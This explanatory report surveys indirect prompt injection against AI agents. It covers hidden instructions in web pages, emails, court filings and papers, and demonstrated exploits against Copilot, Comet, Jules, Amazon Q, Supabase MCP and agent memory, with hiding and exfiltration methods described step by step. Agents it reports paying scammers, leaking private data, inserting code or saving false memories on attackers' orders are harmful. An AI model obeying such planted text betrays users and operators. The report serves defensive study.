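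Some of Unit 42's percentages differ between the text and the descriptions of its charts. HTML attributes make up 19.8% of delivery methods in the text but 18.6% in the chart, and bypassing content moderation makes up 9.5% of attackers' aims in the text but 5.5% in the chart. The text is more likely to be right, because the delivery methods add up to exactly 100% with the 19.8% figure. The text also ranks moderation bypass third among the aims, but 5.5% would put it behind three other categories in the same chart.

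### Injections that crawls miss

Khodayari and Acharya describe their count as a minimum, and nobody knows how much higher the true number is. A phrase search misses new wordings, instructions inside images and sentences written in Unicode tag characters, and it may miss a familiar phrase split up by zero-width characters. It would also miss false claims that contain no instruction, the kind that worked best against phishing detectors in tests by Koide and colleagues.

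A search for a list of English phrases would probably also miss an injection written only in Chinese or Russian. Unit 42 found a page that repeated its instruction in several languages, so that it might still work if a filter blocked the English version. An instruction that a script decodes after the page loads may also be unreadable in the copy a crawler saves.

Common Crawl also leaves out pages that require a login and sites whose owners ask crawlers to stay away, so it misses most social media, as Google points out. It can't include private email, customer records or shared documents either, although an agent working with these may have access to information worth stealing. The crawl may also miss some defensive injections, since owners who object strongly to AI scraping have a reason both to ask crawlers to stay away and to hide instructions in their pages.

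A server can also give an agent a different page from the one it gives everybody else, because programs usually identify themselves when they request a page. According to webhosting.today's *The file nobody watches* (2026), the security company SPLX showed in October 2025 that a one-line check was enough to feed AI crawlers false content, which they then repeated as fact. The software company JFrog had described a similar technique in August.

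Some evidence suggests that websites already make this distinction. Andrews found 139 sites that send a header stating whether they have classified the visitor as an AI bot, and 136 of them classified Common Crawl's crawler as one. The header doesn't mean that those sites changed their pages. If a site gave poisoned pages to every bot it recognised, a copy could end up in Common Crawl, but a site that gave them only to one company's agent would look harmless in the archive. Andrews recommends requesting important pages under an agent's name to see what the server sends. That works for a company checking a few sites it depends on, but nobody has reported doing it for a billion pages.

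## Attack campaigns seen in the wild

Crawls give an idea of how common injections are, but learning what an attacker wanted requires examining the individual page, email or document. An investigator can read the hidden instruction, see how the attacker concealed it and usually work out what kind of system it targeted. It is much harder to establish whether any system obeyed, because the evidence is in the system operator's logs and a victim may never learn of the attack.

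Many incident reports come from companies that sell protection against these attacks. These companies see more attacks than most people because they inspect their customers' traffic, but they have a commercial reason to make the threat sound serious. Their descriptions of hidden text are usually more reliable than their statements about its impact, because other people can check the text.

The table lists the main cases. The one at ICML, a machine learning conference, was a trap that the organisers set for reviewers.

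| Case | Carrier | Hiding method | Intended reader | Goal | Did any system obey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scam advert, 2025 | Web page | Many methods, 24 attempts | AI ad reviewers | Approval of the advert | No confirmed case |
| Fake Python library, 2026 | Web page | JSON-LD, off-screen text | Coding agents that can pay | A $3 payment | 4 of 26 models in a sandbox |
| Fake DeBank site, 2026 | Web page | JSON-LD, text hidden with CSS | Agents that search or browse | Trust and a top ranking | 2 of 26 models misjudged the site in tests |
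| Booking.com invoice, 2025 | Email and malware | Hidden HTML element | AI security scanners | A "benign" verdict | No confirmed case |
| $88,000 invoice, 2026 | Email | Tiny white text in tag characters | Email agents | Forwarding the invoice | No confirmed case |
| Preprints, 2025 | Research papers | Text concealed from human readers | Reviewers' models | A positive review | Unknown |
| ICML trap, 2026 | Research papers | Text concealed from human readers | Reviewers' models | Exposing banned AI use | Yes, in 795 reviews |
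| Brazilian petition, 2026 | Court document | White text | The court's AI | An unchallenged petition | No, the court's tool blocked it |
| Connecticut filings, 2026 | Court documents | Tiny white text | Any AI the court used | Agreement with the plaintiff | No, the court used no AI |

### A scam advert with 24 injections

The page that Unit 42 reported in December 2025 advertised "military glasses", with invented customer comments and a fake discount. Clicking the discount revealed a button that led to a separate shop. The scammers wrote the hidden text for a model that screens adverts, claiming that a compliance team had already validated the advert and repeating the word "approved" several times.

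Many of the 24 attempts used ordinary hiding places, such as zero-size text and custom attributes. Others disguised the wording to get past keyword filters, by replacing Latin letters with Cyrillic ones that look the same or by splitting a command across several HTML elements so that the full sentence appeared only when software joined their text. Another attempt started with the brackets that end a record in JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data, and then added a false field giving the review result as "approved". If an ad checker carelessly pasted the page's text into such a record, the model might mistake the false field for the checker's own data.

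The scammers had labelled the attempts in the source code by layer and technique, so anyone who opened it would have recognised them. Unit 42 thinks they combined so many methods to improve their chances of getting one past the security software. They may also have been testing which ones worked. The page was unusual, since 75.8% of the pages in Unit 42's data contained only one injection.

Unit 42 believes this was the first reported attempt to get past an AI ad reviewer in this way. In its summary, Unit 42 wrote that indirect prompt injection is "being actively weaponized". That fairly describes what the scammers were trying to do, but Unit 42 knew of no confirmed success against a deployed reviewer.

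### A $3 licence key

Two campaigns that came to light in July 2026 combined hidden instructions with search manipulation. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a website that posed as the documentation for a Python library. The attackers filled the page with keywords so that an agent looking for help with the library would find it.

The page's JSON-LD listed a $3 developer licence as the way to fix a missing-key error, with a link to pay by card. A block of off-screen text repeated the instruction. The page also had code to send about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, to the attackers' wallet. After a payment, the page generated a fake key, so an agent might have continued its task without noticing anything wrong.

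Cryptocurrency payments are public, so investigators had a rare chance to look for losses. The wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the site requested, so those payments don't show that the page deceived any agent. The investigators could not have seen any card payments. Zscaler's Amit Banker told SC Media that the attackers may have kept the price low to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits.

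Zscaler tested the page on an agent that could browse the web and make payments. The agent had no spending limit, but the money wasn't real. Four of the 26 models paid: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler calls this "measurable real-world impact", although the test took place in a sandbox. Zscaler also doesn't report how many times it ran each model, and a model that pays only occasionally could easily pass a single test.

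The visible page, rather than the hidden text, may have persuaded the four models. It offered human developers the same fake key and payment methods, and Zscaler reports no test with the hidden text removed.

### A fake finance site

The other campaign apparently aimed to get AI assistants to recommend a fake site to their users. It did not ask agents for money. The attackers copied the branding of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency investments, and used a similar address ending in ".auction". Their JSON-LD falsely named DeBank's real domain as the publisher. In a hidden block near the bottom of the page, they instructed models to rank the site first for searches such as "DeBank Login" and not to mention the word "Auction".

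Zscaler asked the same 26 models which sites were trustworthy sources for DeBank. When it supplied the official site, none of them accepted the fake one. GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when Zscaler supplied other web sources but not the official site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only source. GPT-5.4 apparently did not accept the fake when it was the only source, which suggests that chance played a part. Zscaler again did not test a clean copy of the page for comparison. Supplying the official site seems a good defence, and it should also help against fake sites that contain no hidden instructions.

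Zscaler traced the fake Python library to a GitHub account with ten repositories, each linked to a similar website. The repositories included supposed tools for booking restaurants, automating visa applications and monitoring sales of trainers. Unit 42 also listed the website for the trainers tool, which contained off-screen instructions for agents to buy a pair of $45 running shoes. Unit 42 presented the website as a separate case, but it was evidently part of a larger operation.

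### Emails aimed at security filters

Hidden text in an email can target the filter that decides whether to deliver the message, or an assistant that reads the inbox afterwards. On 6 September 2025, attackers targeted filters with an email that posed as an invoice from Booking.com. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a hidden HTML element that instructed an "LLM" to classify the message as benign and supplied an assessment that its risk was low. The element also contained irrelevant comments in several languages, probably to confuse scanners that check which language a message is in.

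The email's attachment exploited Follina, a Windows vulnerability patched in 2022, to download and run another file. That file also contained an injection, so the attackers apparently expected AI tools to inspect the malware as well as the email. SC Media describes the injections as a way to bypass AI scanners but doesn't name any scanner they bypassed. Its source was StrongestLayer, which sells email security. The company's technology chief said AI security tools often clean their input more thoroughly than chatbots do, but he thought they were vulnerable to the same kinds of attack.

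The attacker's intention is sometimes unclear. TechNadu's *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* describes a phishing email from August 2025 that contained text closely resembling a prompt. The researcher who analysed it thought the attackers were probably trying to mislead AI tools that sort security alerts, but he couldn't rule out that the text was meaningless filler or a deliberate false clue.

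Hidden filler text appears to be more common than hidden instructions. Bertiger and Wescott of the email security company Sublime Security described two typical examples in May 2026. A fake cloud storage warning contained the small print of an Adidas newsletter in zero-size type, and a fake health insurance message contained a passage from an online romance novel in text almost the same colour as the background. The senders hoped that so much harmless text would make a filter's model judge the whole message harmless. Sublime caught both emails. Wescott told IT Brew, "We did not see it work", although he could imagine a situation in which it would.

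Bertiger and Wescott call this "indirect prompt injection", but the filler contains no instruction for a model to follow. They say that the kind of attack that makes headlines, such as telling a model to ignore its instructions, makes up less than 1% of the prompt injection they see. A month later, their colleagues Scholten and Filar (2026) wrote in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that almost all the prompt injection attacks they had seen were attempts to get a benign verdict.

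Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* defines an attack as "direct" if it tries to make an email agent do something, and "indirect" if it tries to change a security system's verdict. Most researchers would call both indirect, so comparing Sublime's figures with other people's can easily mislead readers.

### An invoice for an email agent

On 26 October 2026, Sublime Security published a report on an invoice fraud campaign with a prompt injection aimed at email agents. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) summarises the report. The emails, which Sublime saw on 22 October, mostly went to financial controllers, who manage a company's accounts. The senders posed as the company's own chief executive or co-founder and attached an invoice for about $88,000 that appeared to come from a cybersecurity company. They also invented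 an earlier email conversation and offered a 10% discount that was about to expire.

The attackers concealed the instruction twice, by writing it in Unicode tag characters and putting those characters in a white, one-pixel element. They wanted the agent to forward the email and its PDF, unchanged, to what looked like an accounts-payable address at the company. An accounts clerk or an automated payment system might then have treated the invoice as genuine, especially if it came from the controller's account. Email agents ordinarily forward invoices, so this request would look less suspicious than a command to send secrets to a stranger.

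Sublime tried the email on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summary, and some recognised the injection and recommended reporting the email. Trent doesn't describe any model or customer's agent forwarding the email. A model that never mentioned the text may have ignored it, or software may have removed the tag characters before the model saw it. The attack also didn't need an agent, since the visible invoice could still have fooled the controller.

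*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Barracuda, another email security company, has also found phishing emails written to manipulate both people and AI assistants. An attacker who is already sending a fraudulent email can add an invisible sentence with almost no extra effort, so attackers may keep adding them even if they seldom work.

### Microsoft's spike in tag characters

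Microsoft built a detector for tag characters to find prompt injections in email. Once Microsoft excluded flag emoji, the remaining hits were mostly harmless traces left by email systems, or tests by security researchers. The detector flagged about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. The daily count reached 2.37 million later that month, and volume stayed high until mid-May.

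Phishing emails caused the sixtyfold overnight increase in flagged messages. The messages Microsoft sampled were phishing emails with split words such as "funding", and none contained instructions to an AI. About 96% of the flagged volume fitted one campaign, which offered business loans from hundreds of disposable domains and stopped almost completely at weekends. A few of the unsampled messages may have contained real prompt injections, but not enough to account for the increase.

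Filters that used evidence other than the tag characters, such as the sender's reputation, flagged more than 99% of the messages. The security company IRONSCALES separately reported a loan scam that split words such as "credit" in the same way and used the same email marketing service, ActiveCampaign. The scam was probably part of the same campaign.

The October invoice fraud shows that tag characters in an email can also hide an instruction. Decoding them is a simple way to check for one. The characters in the loan emails decode to single spaces, while those in the invoice email decode to a complete sentence.

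### Hidden text in peer review

In 2025, hidden prompts were found in research preprints, which are papers posted online, often before peer review. Like the prompt that *Publish to Perish* tested on GPT-4o, they were meant to get a favourable review from a reviewer's model. Unit 42 classes both these prompts and the "hire me" messages in CVs as low-impact attempts at manipulation. It is hard to find out whether the preprint prompts changed any real reviews, because reviewers who use a model against the rules have good reason to hide it.

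ICML used the same technique to catch such reviewers. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes the conference's two sets of rules for 2026. One banned reviewers from using language models, and the other allowed them to use the models to understand papers and polish their reviews. No reviewer who strongly preferred the permissive rules had to work under the ban.

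For each paper, the organisers chose two phrases at random from their list of 170,000 and added a hidden instruction to the PDF telling a model to include both in its review. The chance of picking any particular pair was less than one in ten billion, so a reviewer was very unlikely to use both by coincidence. A person also checked every flagged review, in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and was reporting it. The organisers estimated the chance of wrongly flagging even one review covered by the ban at 0.0001.

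They found that 506 reviewers had broken the ban in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total. Of these reviewers, 398 were reviewing as a condition of submitting their own work, and ICML rejected the 497 papers linked to them. It also deleted the flagged reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used a model for more than half of their reviews.

Of these cases, the 795 reviews are the clearest evidence that models obey hidden text in ordinary use. The organisers could see the effect because they wrote the instructions and received the reviews. A security company that finds a hostile web page usually sees only the instructions.

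The result doesn't give a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many reviewers broke the ban without getting caught. The trap worked mainly on people who gave a model the whole PDF and copied its answer, and it was publicly known for most of the review period. In tests shortly before the deadline, most leading models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. The instruction was easy to follow, since a model could add two phrases and still write the review that the user wanted. Compliance with it is therefore a poor guide to how often models would obey an instruction to make a payment.

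### Court filings

A labour court in Brazil fined two lawyers for putting white text in a petition. Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* (2026) describes the text as an instruction to the court's AI not to challenge the petition, regardless of its other instructions. The security company JetStream says the court's AI tool detected and blocked the text.

Bush and Gray (2026) believe a similar case in Connecticut, *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, led to the first US decision to punish a prompt injection aimed at a court (*AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*). A plaintiff without a lawyer filed motions containing instructions in white, 3-point type. The instructions told any AI reading the document to agree with it, according to 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*. The court noticed odd white space on the pages. It then ordered the plaintiff to explain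 why the court shouldn't impose a penalty (Berman, 2026, *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*).

Judge Walter Spader Jr. explained that Connecticut's courts don't use AI to review filings, so the instructions could not have affected the case. He punished the attempt anyway because it was a secret message to the decision-maker that the other side had no chance to answer. The case can continue, but the plaintiff must now file on paper.

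The plaintiff told 404 Media that the hidden text was an "audit" to find out whether the court used AI. But the text was an instruction to agree with the filing, and agreement would be an unreliable sign of AI use because a human judge might also agree. ICML's random phrases could reveal AI use without influencing the model's assessment of the paper.

404 Media also gave the motion to ChatGPT and asked it to decide the case. ChatGPT ruled against the plaintiff and, when asked about injections, replied that it had noticed the hidden text and ignored it. The ruling is better evidence than the reply, because a model's account of what influenced it may be wrong. But the ruling is only one result, with no clean copy of the motion for comparison.

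The plaintiff also objected that the penalty wouldn't prevent hidden text, because light grey letters could survive when a clerk scanned the printed pages. Grey letters could, but white text disappears when printed on white paper.

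## Demonstrated attacks on deployed assistants and shared databases

A hostile page found on the public web shows what an attacker wanted, but rarely whether any system followed its instructions. Security researchers can observe this by attacking a product with their own test accounts. A successful attack proves that one path worked on one version of the product, under conditions the researchers chose. It doesn't show how often the attack would work, since they may have rewritten the text many times first, or that any customer lost data.

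Demonstrations on deployed assistants test the complete product, including the filters, permissions and connections to other services that tests of a model alone leave out. A single successful attack shows that all the safeguards along its route can fail together. A failed retest after the company's fix is weaker evidence about the product's security, because another route may still work.

### ChatGPT search and a fake review page

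In December 2024, *The Guardian* tested whether hidden text could mislead ChatGPT's new search function, then available only to paying customers. *Hidden hints on websites can poison ChatGPT Search*, from heise online, describes a test page that looked like product reviews. When the page contained a hidden instruction to rate a product only positively, ChatGPT did so even though the visible reviews were negative.

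The attack needed no access to the user's accounts. ChatGPT did the task the user had given it, and the harm was in its answer. According to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT search found vulnerable to manipulation*, OpenAI didn't comment on the specific case. Greshake and colleagues had already done much the same to Bing Chat in 2023, although Digital Watch calls the ChatGPT case the first proof of such manipulation on a live AI search tool.

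Tenable (2025), a security company, found a related weakness and asked OpenAI for a security contact the day before *The Guardian*'s article appeared. Its test site recognised the headers that ChatGPT's search bot sent with each request, and sent the bot a page with an injection and everyone else a harmless one. An attacker who does this doesn't need white text, because people never receive the page with the instruction. OpenAI had not deployed a fix when Tenable wrote its advisory. OpenAI has replaced the product's models several times since both findings.

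Hidden text can also distort email summaries. ReversingLabs describes a demonstration by Forcepoint in which an email contained instructions in white, zero-size text for a summariser to ignore the real message, summarise the hidden text instead, and mention neither the instructions nor the real message. The recipient could see 537 of the 1,009 characters that reached the model.

### Comet and the user's other accounts

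An assistant built into a browser can do more damage because it can use every site where the user is logged in. In July 2025, Brave, which makes a competing browser and was developing its own agent, examined Perplexity's Comet. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Kaul Sahib, describes an attack that began with a Reddit comment. The instructions were behind a spoiler tag, which covers text until a reader clicks on it.

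The user only had to open the discussion and click Comet's button to summarise the page. Comet then looked up the user's email address on Perplexity's account page, requested a one-time login code for it and opened the user's Gmail to read the code. Finally, it posted the address and the code as a reply to the Reddit comment, where the attacker could collect them and take over the Perplexity account.

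The same-origin policy, a long-standing browser rule, stops code on one site from reading the user's data on another. It didn't prevent this attack because Comet itself opened Gmail with the user's login, so no code on the Reddit page had to read Gmail. The attacker didn't need to control any of the websites involved.

Brave reported the flaw in Comet to Perplexity on 25 July. Perplexity released a fix on 27 July, but Brave found the next day that it was incomplete. A test on 13 August suggested that Perplexity had solved the problem, so Brave published its report a week later. Brave then added a note that Comet was still not fully protected and that it had reported the flaw again.

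Brave later disclosed similar problems in other AI browsers. Kaul Sahib reports in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in its Atlas browser. Willison (2025) discussed two of the later bugs that October and noted that Brave's post didn't make clear whether the companies had fixed them. These sources don't establish whether current versions of Comet are still vulnerable.

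### EchoLeak and later flaws in Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using the emails and files they can access. In January 2025, the company Aim Security found that an outsider could make Copilot leak this material by sending a single email. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack from Aim's published account:

1. The attacker worded the email as a business request to its human recipient. Microsoft's classifier for injected prompts therefore didn't flag it.
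2. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email together with internal material.
3. Copilot followed the email's instructions and put confidential details into the address of an image in its answer. It wrote the address in a format that Microsoft's link filter didn't catch.
4. The program displaying the answer requested the image automatically. It was set to block unknown sites but allowed a Microsoft Teams service, which forwarded the request, and the data, to the attacker's server.

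The email also contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image. The employee didn't have to click on anything or even open the email. The hiding was unusual because the instructions could be in visible sentences, as long as they sounded like office correspondence.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and Aim published the details on 11 June. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers, but *EchoLeak* calls the flaw the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a product in real use. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, places it among similar attacks on a dozen earlier products. In those attacks the data left when the user clicked a link, so EchoLeak's clearest novelty was that it worked without a click.

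Severity scores for such flaws involve a lot of judgment. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. According to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026), Microsoft gave SearchLeak, a later Copilot flaw, 6.5 because the victim had to click a link, but the database assessed it as needing no user action and gave it 7.5.

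SearchLeak combined prompt injection with two ordinary web flaws to steal emails, security codes and files through Microsoft's Copilot. Microsoft had fixed it by the time the security company Varonis published the details in June 2026. SearchLeak used a different way of getting data out of Copilot from the one closed by the EchoLeak fix a year earlier.

Another attack, ShadowLeak, targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. The threat analysis describes an email with visually hidden instructions to find sensitive data in the inbox and open a web address that included the data. Because the agent runs on OpenAI's servers, the request might leave no trace in the user's browser or in an employer's monitoring of the user's computer. The researchers reported success in 100% of repeated tests, but they were testing a finished attack in their own set-up, and another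 attacker's first attempt could easily be less successful.

### Hidden text in code projects

Programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, propose changes through pull requests, whose descriptions can include comments that don't appear on the page. In June 2025, a researcher at Legit Security put an instruction in one of these comments. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* reports that when a different user asked Copilot Chat, GitHub's assistant, to explain the pull request, the assistant followed the hidden instruction. It had the same permissions as that user, so it could read the user's private projects.

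Getting the data out was harder because GitHub's pages load images only through GitHub's own image service, which rejects any address it hasn't approved in advance. The researcher therefore had GitHub approve a separate image for each letter and symbol, and had Copilot Chat spell out the private text as a row of invisible images. The order of the image requests revealed the text. In the demonstration, the researcher obtained the description of an unpublished security flaw from a private project.

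By 14 August 2025, GitHub had switched off all images in Copilot Chat to fix the problem. This prevented attackers from using images to extract data, but it didn't by itself stop a hidden comment from influencing the assistant's answers. The same researcher had also made Copilot Chat recommend a malicious software package, an attack that doesn't require images.

The flaw became public in October. OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, treats the leak as harm that had already occurred. But Legit Security's account describes only the researcher's demonstration, so people who count incidents from such databases can mistake tests for attacks.

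Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* (2025) examined another GitHub product, a version of Copilot to which a project's maintainer can assign an issue (a bug report or a request). For this agent, GitHub removed HTML comments from the issue first, so Trail of Bits hid its instruction another way. The agent still proposed a change containing a backdoor.

Rehberger used Unicode tag characters against three other coding agents in 2025. Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection* shows a GitHub issue containing a visible request for Google's agent, Jules, to add a harmless comment to some code and an invisible request to add an extra function. Jules wrote a plan, which the software approved automatically, then added the function and ran the code. The characters were also invisible in Jules, but a careful user could have noticed the additional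 steps in the plan.

Google had known since February 2024 that its models could follow instructions written in tag characters, and Rehberger reported the Jules problem in May 2025. The attack still worked in mid-August, after Jules had left its trial phase.

Amazon and Sourcegraph fixed their products sooner. Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection* describes how invisible text in a file, combined with a second flaw, could make Amazon's assistant run commands on the user's computer. Rehberger reported the vulnerability on 5 July 2025, and Amazon considered it resolved by 8 August. Amazon issued no public advisory, so users had no particular reason to update quickly.

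In Embrace The Red's *Amp Code*, invisible text made Sourcegraph's agent find a secret key on the user's machine and send it out in a web address. Sourcegraph responded quickly to the report in June by sanitising the input, apparently before it reached the model. Rehberger considers this fix simple and effective.

In both the Amazon and Amp attacks, Rehberger put a short visible phrase before the hidden characters, telling the agent to act on what followed. He found that this made the attacks more reliable. The phrase probably worked like the hints in Reverse CAPTCHA, where models rarely followed invisible text without a hint. Unlike those hints, the phrase was part of the attacker's own text, so a passive attacker could supply it. A person reading the file might see an odd half-sentence with nothing after it.

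### A support ticket in a Supabase database

In mid-2025, a team at General Analysis showed that controlling who can read and write to a company's database doesn't make its contents safe for an agent to read. The risk is less obvious than with web pages and emails, which come from outside the company.

The demonstration used Supabase, which provides databases for app developers. Supabase's software for agents uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. In *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, Willison (2025) summarises the scenario. An app stores customers' support messages in one table and integration tokens (secret keys for other services) in another. A developer works on the app in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent.

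The attack starts when a customer submits a support ticket containing instructions to the developer's agent. The app stores the ticket like any other. When the developer later asks Cursor to list the latest tickets, the agent queries the database, and the query result puts the customer's text in the same context as the developer's request. If the agent follows the customer's instructions, it reads the table of tokens and adds the contents to the ticket as a new message. The customer then opens the ticket and reads the tokens.

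Every step uses the database as designed. The app accepts the ticket because customers are supposed to submit tickets. The agent can read the tokens and write messages because the developer gave it access to both tables. The customer, who can't read the tokens directly, can write a ticket that an agent with more access will read.

Supabase and its critics describe the database's permissions differently. Row-level security rules determine which rows each user can read or change. In a passage that Willison quotes, General Analysis wrote that the agent's account "bypasses all row-level security". Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) says the rules "remain fully enforced", but adds that the MCP server had higher privileges in this case. Both accounts can be right, because the rules still applied to the customer while the agent used an account exempt from them. Strict rules for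 customers therefore gave little protection once the agent started acting on a customer's instructions.

Much of the text in an ordinary business database comes from outsiders, including reviews, delivery notes, error reports and the names people register with. A query result can put this text next to values the company entered itself, and the model may have only a column name to tell them apart. People who call a database trusted usually mean that it stores entries accurately and shows them only to permitted users, but neither property prevents an entry from being deceptive.

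The attack didn't need white type or invisible characters either. A member of the support team who opened the ticket would have seen the instructions, but the developer had asked an agent to fetch the tickets precisely to avoid looking through them. Ordinary text is effectively hidden when nobody reads the record before the agent does. An attacker who expects a person to look first could still use tag characters, which a text field in a database can usually store.

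Supabase changed its MCP software to wrap query results in warnings telling the model not to follow commands in the data. It tested the warnings on weaker models and experimented with classifiers to detect dangerous content. It concluded that these measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. Many agents ask the user to approve each tool call, which would have given the developer a chance to notice a query for secret keys. Supabase recommends keeping this setting on, but expects users to tire of approving calls and warns that part of a call could be off the screen.

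Read-only mode would have stopped the demonstration, because the agent could not have written the tokens into the ticket. According to Supabase's documentation from July 2026, this mode runs queries as a user who can't change anything and disables the tools that alter projects. Supabase recommends it as the default, but the developer has to switch it on. The developer can also limit the agent to certain groups of tools.

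Read-only mode doesn't limit which data the agent can read. An agent that follows the instructions in a poisoned ticket could still retrieve the tokens and include them in its answer, or send them out through another tool, such as one that fetches web pages. Willison therefore urged Supabase to warn users more explicitly about the remaining risk, and Supabase, in a later post, called prompt injection its "number one concern" even in read-only mode.

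Supabase's main advice is never to connect an agent to a production database, the live one that holds real customers' data. It suggests using a development copy or anonymised data instead, so that an agent that reads a hostile ticket has no real secrets to find. However, Supabase acknowledges that many people who build apps mainly by prompting a model have only one database and develop directly on it. These developers are also the least likely to have a security team.

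As of September 2025, Supabase knew of no reported leak through MCP at any customer. That is some reassurance, but a company that didn't log and review its agent's queries could easily miss such a leak, because it would consist of permitted queries and one new message in a ticket.

### How reading turns into harm

The Supabase agent had all three parts of the lethal trifecta (private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out) through a single connection. In its reply, Supabase restated the three parts "in technical terms" as a model that interprets instructions, tools it can call by itself, and access to private data. This list omits untrusted content, the part developers are most likely to overlook in their own database.

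The table compares the main cases. The last column gives the latest response described in the sources above, but the product may have changed since.

| Case | Untrusted text | Private data in reach | Way to act or send data out | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT search, 2024 | Fake review page | None needed | The answer itself | No comment on the case |
| Comet, 2025 | Reddit comment | Email address, login code | Reply on Reddit | Fixes incomplete; Brave reported the flaw again |
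| EchoLeak, 2025 | Email | Emails and files | Image request through Teams | Server-side fix |
| GitHub Copilot Chat, 2025 | Hidden comment | Private code | Images through GitHub's service | Images switched off |
| Jules, 2025 | GitHub issue | None needed | Writing and running code | Not fixed by mid-August 2025 |
| Amazon Q, 2025 | File | None needed | Running commands | Resolved |
| Amp, 2025 | Text with tag characters | Secret key | Web request | Input sanitised |
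| Supabase, 2025 | Support ticket | Integration tokens | New message in the ticket | Warnings, read-only mode advised |

Stealing data requires all three conditions, but other harms need fewer. Jules could add unwanted code without access to secrets because it had a tool that could make changes. The biased camera review required only that ChatGPT read the page. Howard's algebra quiz, from November 2026, also required only reading. The assistants solved a problem that the user couldn't see, but they had nothing private to reveal and were not asked to send anything.

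In several of these attacks, the data left through a service that the victim's software already allowed. EchoLeak used Teams, CamoLeak used GitHub's image service, and the other two thefts with a named destination used a Reddit thread and a support ticket. Blocking unknown websites is therefore not enough, and anyone assessing an agent also has to check which permitted sites outsiders can read and which permitted services forward requests.

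### Text that persists in memory

The three conditions don't have to occur in the same conversation. Many assistants have a memory feature that saves notes about the user and past tasks and adds some of them to the context later. If the agent saves injected text as a note, the text can come back weeks later, when the original page is gone and the agent has different tools.

*Beyond Prompt Injection*, by Faizan, sets out Forcepoint's threat model for such attacks. In Faizan's example, a company's assistant searches for travel news and opens an attacker's page about bad weather. Hidden text near the bottom describes a fake travel agency as the official provider for emergency bookings. The text extractor returns it along with the visible text, and the assistant saves it as a useful fact. A month later, when the user's flight is cancelled, the assistant recommends the fake agency. TechRadar covered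 the threat model on 9 August 2026 in *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*.

Faizan includes a short Python program that simulates this attack without a language model. The program searches the page for fixed phrases, saves what it finds and repeats it when a question contains a word such as "travel". Its rules guarantee that the attack succeeds, so the simulation makes the steps clear but doesn't measure how often a real assistant would save the text.

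Faizan also proposes giving each memory a risk score before the agent uses it, based on features such as its source and any new contact details. The simulated version is crude and would reject an unconfirmed note that the company's own portal is "the official booking provider", scoring it 75 out of 100 when the threshold for rejection is 50.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, measured the attack on real agents. The agents checked an inbox on a working mail server that contained ordinary emails and one from the attacker. The attack counted as successful only if the agent saved the false memory, its reply to the user didn't reveal this, and the memory changed its behaviour in a new session.

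The attacker could send only one email and received no feedback from the target. The researchers therefore built their own similar agent and used it to train a model, MemGhost, to write effective emails. On 56 cases that MemGhost hadn't trained on, the attack succeeded 87.5% of the time against OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, running GPT-5.4, and 71.4% of the time against an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code software and running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents used different software as well as different models, so the gap can't be attributed to the models alone.

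These rates are far above the 1.6% that Khodayari and colleagues found for injections copied from the web. MemGhost's emails came from extensive training, while most text on the web was written without testing on the target. Zhang and colleagues tried seven other attacks, and none was as reliable as MemGhost. Memory is also a good target because saving facts from email is part of the agent's job, so the attacker's request doesn't conflict with the user's.

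The emails didn't need invisible text because Zhang and colleagues assumed that the user sees the agent's replies but not its tool calls, and doesn't routinely open its memory files. This assumption seems realistic for an agent that checks the inbox on a schedule while the user is away. A user who inspected the files regularly could find the false note, though that gets harder as notes accumulate.

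TechRadar also cites an earlier attack, MINJA, which placed false records in agents' memories more than 95% of the time and achieved its final goal more than 70% of the time. But MINJA's attacker types ordinary queries into the agent and needs no hidden text in a document. A later paper on agents for health records points out that the tests used idealised conditions.

A false memory can do harm without looking like a command. *ZoneClaw* (2026), a paper on protecting agents' memories, describes an inbox containing three useful facts and one false claim, that the company copies all outgoing mail to an outside address for auditing. The user asked the agent to save the new information. When the user asked it in a later session to email a colleague, the agent added the attacker's address as a hidden recipient. In a separate run, a monitoring program checked the note before the agent saved it and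 let it through because auditing was a plausible reason to copy the mail.

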